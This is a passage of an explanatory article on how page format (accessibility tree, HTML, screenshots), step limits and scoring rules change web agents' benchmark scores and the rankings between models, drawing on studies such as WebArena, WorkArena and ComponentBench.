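# Comparing web agents fairly: how page format, step limits and scoring rules affect which model appears better

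## What does a web agent's benchmark score measure?

A web agent is a language model that operates a web browser to do a task for someone, such as finding a price, filling in a form or posting a message. Researchers compare web agents by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. The score is usually the success rate, the percentage of tasks the agent completed.

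A web agent's benchmark score measures the model together with the software that runs it and the method used to grade it. A language model has no direct contact with a website, so other software fetches the page, turns it into something the model can read, carries out the model's choices and ends the run. Then a program, a second model or a person grades the result. People tend to read the score as a fact about the model alone, but a model that scores 60% isn't necessarily better at using the web than one that scores 55%.

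### From task to final answer

The software around the model is called the harness, or sometimes the "scaffold". The harness starts a run by opening a browser on some page and putting the task into the model's prompt, with a list of the actions the harness can carry out.

1. The harness makes an observation of the current page. This can be the page's HTML code, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree, which is a compact text outline of the page's content and controls that browsers produce for screen readers.
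2. The model reads the task, the observation and whatever record of earlier steps the harness has kept. It usually reasons in writing for a few sentences and then names an action.
3. The harness turns the named action into an operation on a particular element or point of the page, a step known as grounding. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, give every element a number, so that "click [1582]" presses the button that the accessibility tree lists as "[1582] Add to Cart".
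4. The website responds, perhaps with a new page, and the harness makes the next observation.

The cycle ends when the model issues a stop action, with an answer if the task called for one. It also ends when the agent reaches the step limit, the largest number of actions the harness allows. Zhou and colleagues set this limit at 30. They also ended a run after three invalid actions in a row, or when the agent repeated one action more than three times on an unchanged page, since such runs rarely recover. A run's trajectory is the full record of its observations, actions and final answer.

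Step 3 can go wrong in ways that have little to do with planning. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) shows an agent failing to click a "Google Search" button because an auto-complete menu covers it. BrowserGym includes the browser's error message with the next observation, which gives the model a chance to correct itself. If a harness dropped the message, the same model would have to guess why the click failed.

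### The loop in symbols

Researchers usually model this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. A decision process is a sequence of choices that change a situation. "Markov" means that the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only some of the situation. For example, a shop's page shows a price and a button, but not the stock records and order history in the database behind it.

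Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, use this version. At step t the site is in a hidden state sₜ. The model receives an observation oₜ and picks an action aₜ according to its policy π, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions:

π(aₜ | I, oₜ, earlier observations and actions)

Here I stands for the prompt with the task in it. The site then moves to a new state, and the agent gets a view of that state:

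sₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, aₜ)  and  oₜ₊₁ = Ω(sₜ₊₁)

P is the transition function and Ω the observation function. The loop runs until the agent stops or t reaches the step limit, Tₘₐₓ. A reward function R then scores the run, normally 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is called a terminal reward because it is given only once, at the end. The benchmark score is the average reward over N tasks, (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N.

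| Symbol | Meaning | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| S, P | The site's possible states, and how actions change them | The website |
| O, Ω | The possible observations, and how a state becomes one | The harness |
| A, Tₘₐₓ | The available actions, and how many the agent may take | The harness, sometimes under the benchmark's rules |
| π | Which action follows from what the agent has read | The model, working from a prompt that the harness assembles |
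| R | Whether the run counts as a success | The scorer |

The policy π depends on the harness as well as the model, because the harness writes both of the policy's inputs, the prompt and the history. BrowserGym, for example, supplies the page structure, the accessibility tree and the screenshot, and leaves each agent's developer to filter and format them. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and gives the harness six jobs: observation, context, control, action, state and verification. Verification here means that the harness checks work and recovers from errors during the run, whereas R comes from outside the agent after the run is over.

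Definitions of R also differ in what the scorer may look at. Enomoto and colleagues define R as a function of the last action and the states immediately before and after it. Zhou and colleagues define it over the whole sequence of actions and states, so a scorer can also examine pages the agent visited along the way.

### Four benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues' WebArena benchmark runs on websites that researchers host themselves: a shop, a discussion forum, a GitLab server for software projects and the back office of an online store. It also provides a map and an offline Wikipedia as aids. Its 812 tasks come from 241 templates. Programs with fixed rules compare the agent's answer with a reference answer or inspect the site's pages and database for the change the task required. A few tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent passes those only by reporting that they can't be done. Researchers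 can reset every site to a saved copy so that each agent starts from the same data.

*WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on office software. Its 33 kinds of task, with 19,912 variants, run on cloud copies of ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage requests, records and orders. The checkers query the database for the entry the agent should have made, examine the page, or compare the answer with a list of acceptable ones. For example, if the stored answer is "8.5/10", "85%" also passes.

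*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on the live web, with 643 tasks on 15 sites such as Amazon, Booking and GitHub. Flight prices and news pages change, and only 22.3% of the tasks have a reference answer that the team considered stable, so people grade the agents' runs. The team also tested GPT-4V, a language model, as a cheaper judge. When it was given the agent's answer and all the screenshots from a run, its verdicts matched those of people 85.3% of the time.

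Online-Mind2Web also uses live sites, with 300 tasks on 136 of them. People grade the runs, and a model judge named WebJudge agrees with them in about 85% of cases. WebJudge first identifies a task's key requirements and the screenshots relevant to them. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built the benchmark because developers were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager and they doubted that its tasks were hard enough. To test this, they wrote a deliberately crude agent that types a query into Google, opens a result and looks for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, against 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. An agent can therefore earn a good part of a high WebVoyager score while hardly using the websites the tasks are about.

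### WebArena from 2023 to 2026

The best agent that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the WebArena tasks, while five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of them. Half of the students' failures came from misreading the request or leaving part of it undone, such as giving only a customer's name when the task asked for a name and an email address. Even the human score therefore depends partly on how carefully the students followed instructions.

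Later agents have surpassed that GPT-4 result. The highest published score on all 812 tasks appears to be 75.7%, from *cotomi Act* (2026), a browser agent that also learns office routines by watching its user. On the 179 tasks in the human sample, it scored 80.4%, slightly above the students' score.

Better models don't account for all of the 61-point rise in three years. By 2024, a GPT-4 agent in the harness of Drouin and colleagues had already reached 25.4%. The prompt in *cotomi Act* clarifies the format of answers, and some rival systems add hints about how to navigate the particular sites. Steel.dev, a vendor that tracks published WebArena results, ranks a system named WebTactix first at 74.3%, but that percentage leaves 13 tasks out of the total. WebTactix completed 594 tasks, which is 73.2% of all 812. Two NVIDIA models lower on the same list ran with a limit of 100 steps, while the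 original agents had 30.

Newer comparisons name the harness as well as the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists Claude Sonnet 4 twice on Online-Mind2Web, at 36.7% with the SeeAct harness and 40.0% with Browser-Use. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) also names both in its results for WebArena's successor, which has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications. OpenAI's Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 share the best score there, 62.3%.

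### One run under six sets of rules

An invented run shows how much the rules alone can affect the result. The task, on a self-hosted shop, is "What does the 40-litre hiking backpack cost?", and the reference answer is "$89.50". The agent searches for the wrong word, browses two product categories, sets a filter incorrectly and recovers. Its sixteenth action opens the right page. At step 17 it finds the price and stops with the answer "The backpack costs 89.50 US dollars."

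Most people would accept that, but whether the benchmark counts it as a success depends first on the step limit. He et al. allowed 15 steps on WebVoyager, and Drouin et al. allowed 15 on WorkArena. A 15-step limit ends the run before the agent has seen the price, so the run fails under any grader. WebArena's limit of 30 lets the agent finish, and the outcome then depends on the checker. Zhou et al. use three ways of comparing text. An exact match requires the answer to be identical to the reference, and a must-include check requires it to contain a given string, here "89.50". For a fuzzy match, a language model decides whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing.

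| Step limit | Exact match | Must include "89.50" | Fuzzy match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 30 | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The model is the same in all six cells. Small details matter as well: had the person who wrote the must-include check stored "$89.50", with the dollar sign, the run would have failed there too. (The example also holds the agent's behaviour fixed. A model that knew it had only 15 steps might have searched differently.)

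These rules are reasonable. Seventeen steps is slow for a price lookup, and someone paying for each step may well want slow agents to fail. Exact matching makes sense when answers have a standard format or another program will read them. But a benchmark with a tight step limit and exact matching measures speed and the ability to follow a format as well as the ability to find prices, and a single percentage doesn't show which of these an agent lacked.

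### Confounds

A confound is a condition that differs between the things being compared, or affects them unequally, and so could explain a difference that people credit to something else. If model A scores higher than model B but had 30 steps while B had 15, the step limit is a confound, because A's lead could come from the extra steps. Giving both models the same limit removes that explanation, but the limit could still lower one model's score more than the other's.

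Write A(c) and B(c) for the two models' scores under a shared condition c, and A(c′) and B(c′) for their scores once the condition changes to c′. The gap between the models then changes by

[A(c′) − A(c)] − [B(c′) − B(c)]

If both scores move by the same number of points, the result is zero. Suppose that 20 WebArena tasks have faulty reference answers, and that both models would otherwise have passed all 20. Each loses about 2.5 points. Both scores are too low, but the gap between them is right. (The shift has to be equal in points. A condition that halves every score turns 40% against 30% into 20% against 15%, which keeps the order and halves the gap.)

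Suppose A writes prices as "$89.50" and B writes them as "89.50 US dollars". An exact-match checker that expects A's format fails B on every such task and passes A, although both find the same prices. Part of the gap between their scores then comes from the scoring rule, even though both models ran under identical rules.

Something close to this happened in the original WebArena experiments. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5 with and without one instruction in the prompt, which told the agent to answer "N/A" if it believed the task was impossible. Their percentages imply that 36 of the 812 tasks really were impossible, and they work out to these counts:

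| Model and prompt | Possible tasks solved, of 776 | Impossible tasks recognised, of 36 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the instruction | 67 | 28 | 11.70% |
| GPT-4 without it | 101 | 16 | 14.41% |
| GPT-3.5 with the instruction | 50 | 21 | 8.75% |
| GPT-3.5 without it | 47 | 3 | 6.16% |

The instruction made GPT-4 give up too easily, and it declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Without the instruction, GPT-4 solved 34 more feasible tasks and still recognised 16 of the impossible ones. GPT-3.5 solved three fewer feasible tasks without it, and the number of impossible tasks it recognised fell from 21 to 3. The models picked their actions partly at random, so a rerun would shift these counts. Chance may account for the three lost tasks, but it is unlikely to explain the fall from 21 to 3.

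GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was 2.95 points or 8.25 points, depending on one sentence in the prompt both models shared. GPT-4 came out ahead either way, but the top three systems on Steel.dev's tracker are within 3.1 points of one another, so a 5.3-point swing would be enough to reorder them.

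## Does the form in which a page is shown decide which model wins?

The page format can decide which model wins if the models are close or if one of them is bad at something the format requires, such as clicking an exact point in an image. In one experiment, switching from accessibility trees to HTML turned a tie between two models into an 18-point lead. In another, switching from numbered elements to screen coordinates turned a model's 4-point lead into a 28-point deficit. Models of very different strength seem more likely to keep their order when the format changes.

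### One button in three forms

Imagine a shop's page with an "Add to cart" button, most of which lies under a floating "Need help?" bubble. The HTML that reaches the agent might contain these two elements:

```
<button id="27" style="position:absolute; left:600px; top:500px;
  width:160px; height:40px; z-index:1">Add to cart</button>
<div id="31" style="position:absolute; left:660px; top:440px;
  width:200px; height:120px; z-index:10">Need help?</div>
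```

The accessibility tree keeps the role and text of each element and drops the rest:

```
[27] button 'Add to cart'
[31] StaticText 'Need help?'
```

A screenshot shows the bubble, with a strip of button sticking out on its left.

An agent that reads text names the element it wants to click, here with click(27). Browser-automation software then normally aims at the element's centre, (680, 520), which is under the bubble, so the click fails. Nothing in the tree shows this. A careful model could predict it from the HTML, because the bubble's rectangle contains that point and the bubble has a higher z-index, the number that sets which element lies on top. An agent with the screenshot names a point instead, and it can pick (630, 520), where the button is still visible.

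Other forms work better on other pages. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that a text form can include a button far down the page, while an agent with screenshots may have to scroll to see it. The quality of the tree depends on how well the site's developers marked up the page. According to *Region4Web* (2026), the tree gives weaker clues when a page draws its content on a canvas, a blank area that a script paints on. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans several platforms, uses only screenshots in its main experiments because tree data can be incomplete or missing.

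Screenshots can also leave out information an agent needs. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that clicked the same dropdown menu nine times and gave up. The browser draws a native dropdown's options outside the page, so they never appeared in the agent's screenshots. Han also found sites that hide digits behind a custom font, so a number is readable in a screenshot but meaningless in the page's text.

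### Accessibility trees against HTML

Most developers of web agents shorten pages before a model reads them, because early models couldn't take in a whole page of HTML and irrelevant text can distract models that can. Enomoto and colleagues tested whether shortening still helps. They used the first level of WorkArena, with ten variants of each kind of task (330 tasks in all), and ran every model in the same harness with a limit of 15 steps. All the agents referred to page elements by id. Per step, gpt-5.1 read about 6,700 tokens (word fragments) with the accessibility tree and about 56,700 with HTML.

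The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed. The brackets show how much the model could reason in writing before acting, given as "low" or "high" effort for some models and as a maximum number of tokens for gemini-2.5-flash. The first six rows are for proprietary models, and the rest are for models with openly available weights.

| Model | Tree | HTML | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
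| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 67.0 | +14.6 |
| gpt-5.1 (high) | 55.8 | 73.3 | +17.5 |
| gpt-5.1 (low) | 49.1 | 57.9 | +8.8 |
| gemini-2.5-flash (16,384) | 45.5 | 56.7 | +11.2 |
| gemini-2.5-flash (128) | 28.5 | 34.5 | +6.0 |
| o3-mini (high) | 39.7 | 32.1 | −7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b (high) | 46.7 | 38.8 | −7.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b (low) | 33.6 | 24.8 | −8.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b (high) | 46.4 | 27.6 | −18.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b (low) | 20.0 | 18.2 | −1.8 |
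| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 45.0 | 39.8 | −5.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Thinking | 33.2 | 26.1 | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Instruct | 22.7 | 25.5 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.2 | 3.6 | −14.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 1.2 | +1.2 |

Enomoto and colleagues conclude that more capable models do better with HTML and less capable ones with the tree. They treated proprietary models as more capable and open models as less capable, and the table fits their conclusion only loosely. Four configurations score almost the same on the tree, at 45.0% to 46.7%: gemini-2.5-flash with the large budget, the two gpt-oss models at high effort, and the largest Qwen. Switching to HTML changes their scores by +11.2, −7.9, −18.8 and −5.2 points. If success with the tree measures capability, these four are about equally capable, so capability can't explain why HTML affects them so differently. Skill at finding things in long inputs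 may be a better explanation, and the team uses it to explain o3-mini's loss.

The team also concludes that more reasoning increases the benefit of HTML. That holds for gpt-5.1, whose gain from HTML rose from 8.8 to 17.5 points, and for gemini-2.5-flash. But for gpt-oss-20b, high effort added 26.4 points to the tree score and only 9.4 to the HTML score, so the penalty for HTML grew from 1.8 to 18.8 points.

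A developer who runs Claude Sonnet 4.6 or gpt-5.1 on pages like these has good reason to try HTML, even though it requires more than eight times as much input. But someone comparing models can't choose a neutral format, because each one helps some of the 15 configurations more than others.

### A tie that became an 18-point lead

Take gpt-oss-120b at high effort and gemini-2.5-flash with the large budget.

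| | Tree | HTML | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (high) | 46.7% (154 tasks) | 38.8% (128 tasks) | −7.9 |
| gemini-2.5-flash (16,384) | 45.5% (150 tasks) | 56.7% (187 tasks) | +11.2 |
| Lead of gemini-2.5-flash | −1.2 | +17.9 | +19.1 |

The gap between the models changes by [56.7 − 45.5] − [38.8 − 46.7] = 19.1 points. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of the page's form depends on the model.

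gpt-oss-120b leads on the tree and Gemini leads on HTML, but only Gemini's lead is large enough to mean much. With 330 tasks, chance alone tends to produce a gap of about 4 points between scores like these (the standard error). gpt-oss-120b's lead is 1.2 points, or four tasks, and a rerun could easily undo it. Gemini's lead is 59 tasks, or about 18 points. A team that used only the tree would have correctly reported a tie, while a team that used only HTML would have correctly reported a clear win for Gemini.

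The same results contain a fuller reversal. On the tree, gpt-oss-20b at high effort beats gemini-2.5-flash with the small budget by 17.9 points, far more than chance would explain. On HTML it trails by 6.9 points, a little under two standard errors, so gemini-2.5-flash is probably ahead there.

### Notation, layout and invented ids

The two page forms in this experiment differed in notation as well as length. The harness wrote the tree with indentation and the HTML with tags, so a model trained on more tagged text might have done better with HTML for that reason alone. To check, Enomoto and colleagues ran some of the models with the content of each form in both notations.

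Notation mattered a good deal. Replacing tags with indentation lowered HTML scores from 56.7% to 48.2% for gemini-2.5-flash, from 38.8% to 26.7% for gpt-oss-120b and from 27.6% to 14.8% for gpt-oss-20b. Tags also helped models read the tree, raising gpt-5.1's score from 55.8% to 60.0% and reducing its gain from using HTML instead of the tree from 17.5 points to 13.3.

But notation doesn't explain why the two models respond differently to HTML. When both contents use indentation, gpt-oss-120b loses 20.0 points by moving to HTML and gemini-2.5-flash gains 2.7, so the interaction grows to 22.7 points. Gemini's gain does look weaker. It amounts to about nine tasks, well within chance, so it is hard to conclude that Gemini benefits from HTML "regardless of format", as the team puts it.

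The HTML also included styling data, such as the z-index in the cart example, and the tree did not. To see whether this helped, the team counted grounding errors, meaning actions that the browser software rejected or couldn't carry out, but excluded failures caused by the network.

When gpt-oss-20b moved from the tree to HTML, it named far more elements that did not exist. Such errors hardly changed in gpt-5.1, while in gemini-2.5-flash they rose sharply with the small reasoning budget but stayed low with the large one. With HTML, every model made fewer clicks that another element intercepted, and the drop was largest for the stronger models. Enomoto and colleagues suspect that these stronger models used the z-index to see which elements lay on top, but they didn't test this by removing the styling and running the HTML again. Adding positions to the tree would be another way to test it.

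The gains also came from particular kinds of task. HTML helped with filtering lists, sorting them and reading charts. It tended to hurt with filling in records and ordering from a catalogue. Of the 14.6 points that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained, 11.8 came from list filters, which is about 39 of the benchmark's 60 filter tasks. On the other 270 tasks HTML was worth about 3 points to it. Meanwhile gpt-oss-20b lost 11.2 points on catalogue orders alone. A benchmark with fewer filters and more orders would have made the tree look better for most of these models. (The category figures for the two Qwen "Thinking" models don't add up to their overall changes, so it is safer to ignore them.)

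### How much of the past the agent sees

A harness also decides how many earlier pages to leave in the prompt. Enomoto and colleagues kept the tree as the page form and compared four settings: no earlier pages, the last four, the last nine, and the last nine with only the changes from one page to the next. Selected results, again in percent:

| Model | None | Last 4 | Last 9 | Last 9, changes only |
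|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.1 (high) | 55.8 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| gemini-2.5-flash (16,384) | 45.5 | 48.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| gemini-2.5-flash (128) | 28.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 33.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (high) | 46.7 | 49.1 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b (low) | 33.6 | 37.6 | 40.0 | 39.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b (high) | 46.4 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| Input tokens per step, gpt-5.1 (high) | 6,720 | 26,184 | 39,011 | 13,670 |

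Most of these gains are small enough that each could be chance, but together they are more convincing because history raised the score in 26 of 27 comparisons across nine configurations. Agents with a history repeated their previous action less often, especially when they had little room to reason, and agents that repeated less tended to succeed more. Sending only the changes gave about the same benefit in most cases and used roughly a third of the tokens.

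History helped some models much more than others. Keeping four earlier pages raised gemini-2.5-flash's score by 10.9 points with the small reasoning budget, but gpt-oss-20b's by only 0.3 points. It also reduced gemini-2.5-flash's gain from the larger reasoning budget, from 17.0 points with no history to 8.8. Part of the apparent benefit of reasoning may have come from compensating for the missing pages.

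The order of two close models can also change with the amount of history they are given. At low effort, gpt-oss-120b leads the small-budget Gemini by 5.1 points without history, trails it by 1.8 with four pages of history and leads by 0.6 with nine, but none of these gaps is large enough to trust.

### Why a new form usually brings new actions

The tree and the HTML both contain ids, so swapping one for the other didn't require changing the agent's actions. A plain screenshot has no ids, so a model that sees only the screenshot has no basis for choosing click(27). A model also can't tell from the tree alone where the button is on the screen. A common compromise is the marked screenshot, or set-of-marks, in which the harness draws a number on each element the agent can use.

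| What the agent sees | Can it act by id? | Can it act by coordinates? |
|---|---|---|
| Tree or HTML | Yes | Only if the text includes positions |
| Plain screenshot | No | Yes |
| Marked screenshot | Yes | Yes |

Comparing an accessibility tree with a plain screenshot tests both how well the model reads each format and how well it uses the actions that go with it. Only a screenshot with numbered elements allows a direct test of the actions, because the image can stay the same while the agent switches from choosing an element's number to giving the coordinates of a point.

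Text formats can also remove page elements that an agent needs in order to act. In *WEB$HELL*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave browser actions to agents designed for web research, which read cleaned text, and tested them on 100 tasks from WebArena-Verified, a re-audited version of WebArena. These agents did worse than agents built for browsing, although all of them used GPT-5.6-Luna. Cleaning the text often removes the buttons and input fields that the actions refer to. An agent given both the cleaned text and the tree completed 74.0% of the tasks, compared with an average of 54.7% for three browsing agents, but it read about seven times as many tokens per call.

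*WebMall* shows how a mismatch between page form and actions can distort a comparison of models. Peeters, Steiner and colleagues (2025), in *WebMall*, built four simulated electronics shops and 91 tasks that require agents to search and compare across them, with a limit of 50 steps. The current version of their paper compares GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. These are the percentages of tasks completed in two of the five task groups, where "memory" means a scratchpad for the agent's own notes:

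| Task group and model | Tree | Tree and memory | Tree and screenshot | Screenshot only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific product, GPT-5.4 | 69.3 | 65.2 | 52.3 | 64.4 |
| Specific product, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 51.5 | 68.9 | 39.4 | 0.0 |
| Cheapest offer, GPT-5.4 | 54.4 | 63.3 | 43.3 | 36.7 |
| Cheapest offer, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 54.4 | 54.4 | 16.7 | 3.3 |

When searching for the cheapest offer, the models tie if they are given the tree, but GPT-5.4 leads by 33 points if they are given only screenshots. When searching for specific products, GPT-5.4 leads by 18 points with the tree, but Qwen leads slightly once both models have a scratchpad. The task groups are small, and Qwen's lead amounts to about one task.

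Qwen can find products with the tree, so it presumably understands what a shop looks like, and its zero needs another explanation. Peeters and colleagues read the records of its runs and found that the agent kept repeating the same click on an element that was invisible or no longer there, until the harness stopped it or it ran out of steps. On average it used 49 of its 50 steps. They conclude that Qwen couldn't keep track of which item in the picture had which id while the page redrew. GPT-5.4 managed this well enough to complete 64.4% of the specific searches. The gap is real, but it comes from a skill that an agent wouldn't need if it could click on points, so it is weak evidence of how well Qwen reads a screenshot.

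Adding a screenshot to the accessibility tree gave different results in two studies. On WorkArena, it changed the scores of the eight configurations that accept images by between −0.2 and +6.7 points. In *WebMall*, it lowered GPT-5.4's score by 17 points on finding specific products and by 11 on finding the cheapest offers, but it helped on completing purchases. It seems unsafe to assume that either result applies to another site.

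### Numbered elements against screen coordinates

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of actions. It has 2,910 short tasks, each about one component of a modern web page, such as a date picker, a slider or a table with filters. A person typically needs two steps per task, and the agents had 20. A program checks the final state of the component. Six models ran in one harness with three forms of page: the tree together with a screenshot, a marked screenshot, and a plain screenshot. Agents specified where to act by element id in the first two forms and by coordinates in the third.

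| Model | Tree and screenshot, ids | Marked screenshot, ids | Plain screenshot, coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 74.7 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7 | 73.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0 | 54.4 | 50.5 |

Gemini 3 Flash comes first throughout, so the form doesn't decide the winner here, but it does change the order of the other models. GPT-5 mini is second of six with the tree and last with coordinates. It beats GPT-5.4 mini by 4.0 points in the first column and loses to it by 28.2 in the last. With this many tasks, each score is accurate to within about 2 points, so both gaps are larger than chance would explain. The ranking of these two models therefore reverses, whereas the WorkArena example began from a tie.

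The middle column helps separate reading from acting. GPT-5 mini loses 4.6 points without the tree's text and another 29.6 when it has to give coordinates instead of numbers, so its weakness is in pointing. Qwen3-VL-235B loses 22.6 points without the text and only 3.9 more without the numbers, so it apparently depends on reading the page's structure. GPT-5.4 does better with coordinates than with numbers, perhaps because the numbered marks clutter the picture. The separation isn't perfect, since the marks also show the model which parts of the page it can use.

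The amount of clutter on a benchmark's pages can also change which form works best for a given model. On pages without clutter, GPT-5.4 scored 86.1% with coordinates and 81.6% with the tree. At medium clutter, it scored 72.6% with coordinates and 82.3% with the tree. Averaged over the models, medium clutter lowered scores by 14.3 points with coordinates and 0.2 points with the tree. No form was best for every component. On drag-and-drop tasks, for instance, agents averaged 72.1% with the tree, 57.4% with coordinates and 31.8% with marks.

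These tasks need almost no planning, so they are good for testing clicks in isolation but poor for predicting whether an agent can complete a longer task. Guan and colleagues point out that small failures compound. If a longer task needs five such interactions and each independently succeeds 80% of the time, the agent completes the task in about a third of its attempts.

### When the harness misses the target

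A coordinate is meaningful only if its origin is specified. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) measures points from the top left corner of the visible window, and notes that these differ from positions on the full page or in a resized image. If a harness confuses them, clicks land in the wrong place and the model appears unable to aim.

This happened to Han, whose agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and started from code written for another model, UI-TARS. The harness took screenshots of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, and the service that ran Claude shrank them to about 1,440 by 810 before passing them to the model. Claude gave coordinates for the smaller image, but the harness applied them to the larger one, so a click meant for (1200, 800) landed at (900, 600). Han noticed that none of 1,312 clicks had fallen in the right-hand or bottom quarter of the screen, and confirmed the cause using a test image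 with six markers at known positions.

After the correction, clicks that had missed by 122 to 189 pixels landed within 5 pixels of the target. On 24 tasks, successes rose from 8 to 20, and the share of runs that hit the step limit fell from 67% to 4%. The new version also contained other changes, but Han attributes most of the gain to the correction. If someone had compared several models in the original harness, the fault would have affected only those whose screenshots were shrunk before reaching them.

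Less dramatic versions may be common. In *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often actions took effect in their own harness. Actions by id worked 88.9% of the time when the harness found the element directly, while coordinate actions worked 38.6% of the time. That comparison overstates the advantage of ids, because the harness sent the difficult cases to a backup method that worked only 16.1% of the time. With both routes counted, actions by id still did much better than coordinate actions, succeeding about 64% of the time. The researchers accept that their screenshot results measure their own clicking code as much as the screenshots.

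Ids also have a weakness, because the numbers themselves can affect which element a model picks. In many harnesses, the browser assigns new numbers to the elements at every step. When Wei and colleagues shuffled the numbers and left the page unchanged, a model with 235 billion parameters picked a different element in 12.5% of steps, and one with 4 billion did so in 20.0%. The numbers carry no information, so a model that ignored them would have picked the same element each time.

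### The best form depends on the tasks

Those checks belong to a larger experiment. Wei and colleagues gave three models six forms of page in a single harness. The models were Qwen3-VL-235B, the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, and Gemma-3-4B. The tasks came from WebArena and from VisualWebArena, a related benchmark in which many tasks depend on images. Three of the forms, with the two Qwen models:

| Tasks and model | Tree | Marked screenshot | Plain screenshot |
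|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena classifieds, Qwen 235B | 17.4 | 27.2 | 25.0 |
| VisualWebArena classifieds, Qwen 4B | 6.3 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| VisualWebArena forum, Qwen 235B | 14.3 | 14.8 | 7.4 |
| VisualWebArena forum, Qwen 4B | 5.9 | 7.4 | 2.5 |
| WebArena forum, Qwen 235B | 26.9 | 22.1 | 19.2 |
| WebArena forum, Qwen 4B | 16.3 | 13.5 | 9.6 |

Marked screenshots are best on the classifieds site, and the tree is best on the WebArena forum tasks. When the team repeated some of the classifieds runs, 12% to 14% of the outcomes changed, and they estimate that the smallest gap detectable in one run is about 4 points. The advantage of marks on the classifieds site is well above that, at 8.0 and 9.8 points, but the tree's 4.8-point advantage for the larger Qwen on WebArena is only just above it.

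The two sets of forum tasks run on the same software, so the website can't be the whole explanation. The kind of task also matters. Using a simple word search, the team picked out 71 of the 224 classifieds tasks as seeming to be about how something looks. On those 71, the larger Qwen scored 22.5 points higher with a plain screenshot than with the tree. On the remaining tasks, the difference was 0.7 points.

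Although the ranking of the forms changes, the ranking of the models does not. The larger Qwen beat the smaller one in all six forms on all three sets of tasks. The smaller Qwen beat Gemma in all twelve comparisons between them, once by a single task. The size of the lead varied with the form, and on WebArena the larger Qwen led the smaller by between 8.7 and 19.2 points. Any one form was therefore enough to tell which Qwen was better, but not by how much.

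If the best form varies by task, a harness could choose one for each task. Wei and colleagues tried five ways of doing this, and none reliably beat using one well-chosen form throughout. With a perfect choice for each task, the larger Qwen would have solved 43.3% of tasks on the classifieds site, against 27.2% with the best single form, but the higher figure counts a task as solved if any of six attempts succeeded. Running the same form a second time solved 4.9% to 7.6% of tasks that the first run had missed, and adding the most useful second form solved 7.1%. If a harness tries several forms and keeps the best result, much of its score may come from the extra attempts.

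### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated the comparison of trees and HTML with models newer than those tested on WorkArena, the latest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The newest model in *ComponentBench* and *WebMall* is GPT-5.4, which is older than GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the leading models on WebArena-Pro. Newer models may have less trouble with coordinates. GPT-5 mini, from 2025, scored 48.9% with them, while its 2026 successor, GPT-5.4 mini, scored 77.1% and did slightly better with coordinates than with marks. Long HTML could also become less of a problem as models get better at reading long inputs, but the effect of thinking on gpt-oss-20b is a reason not to assume that this will be true of every model.

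## Does a longer step limit change which agent wins?

A longer step limit can change which agent wins if one agent has mostly finished its work by the shorter limit and the other is still making progress. In published experiments on web tasks, a longer limit has more often widened or narrowed a lead than reversed it, and the clearest reversal comes from tests on 3D scenes. Still, when researchers doubled the limit on a set of long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 44.5% to 76.5%, while a weaker model's score did not improve.

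### The success curve

Write F(T) for the share of a benchmark's N tasks that an agent has completed by step T:

F(T) = (number of tasks completed in T steps or fewer) / N

This curve can't fall as T grows, because a task completed by step 20 is also complete by step 50. A benchmark with a limit of T steps reports the curve's height at T. It normally records a run that is still going at step T as a failure, just like a run that ended with a wrong answer, although only the unfinished run might have succeeded under a longer limit.

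U(T) is the share of runs still unfinished at step T. Without a limit, the agent would score between F(T), if all its unfinished runs failed, and F(T) + U(T), if they all succeeded.

Two hypothetical agents attempt 100 tasks. Agent A answers from the first page that looks right, while Agent B compares several pages and checks its answer before stopping.

| Step limit | A: completed | A: unfinished | B: completed | B: unfinished |
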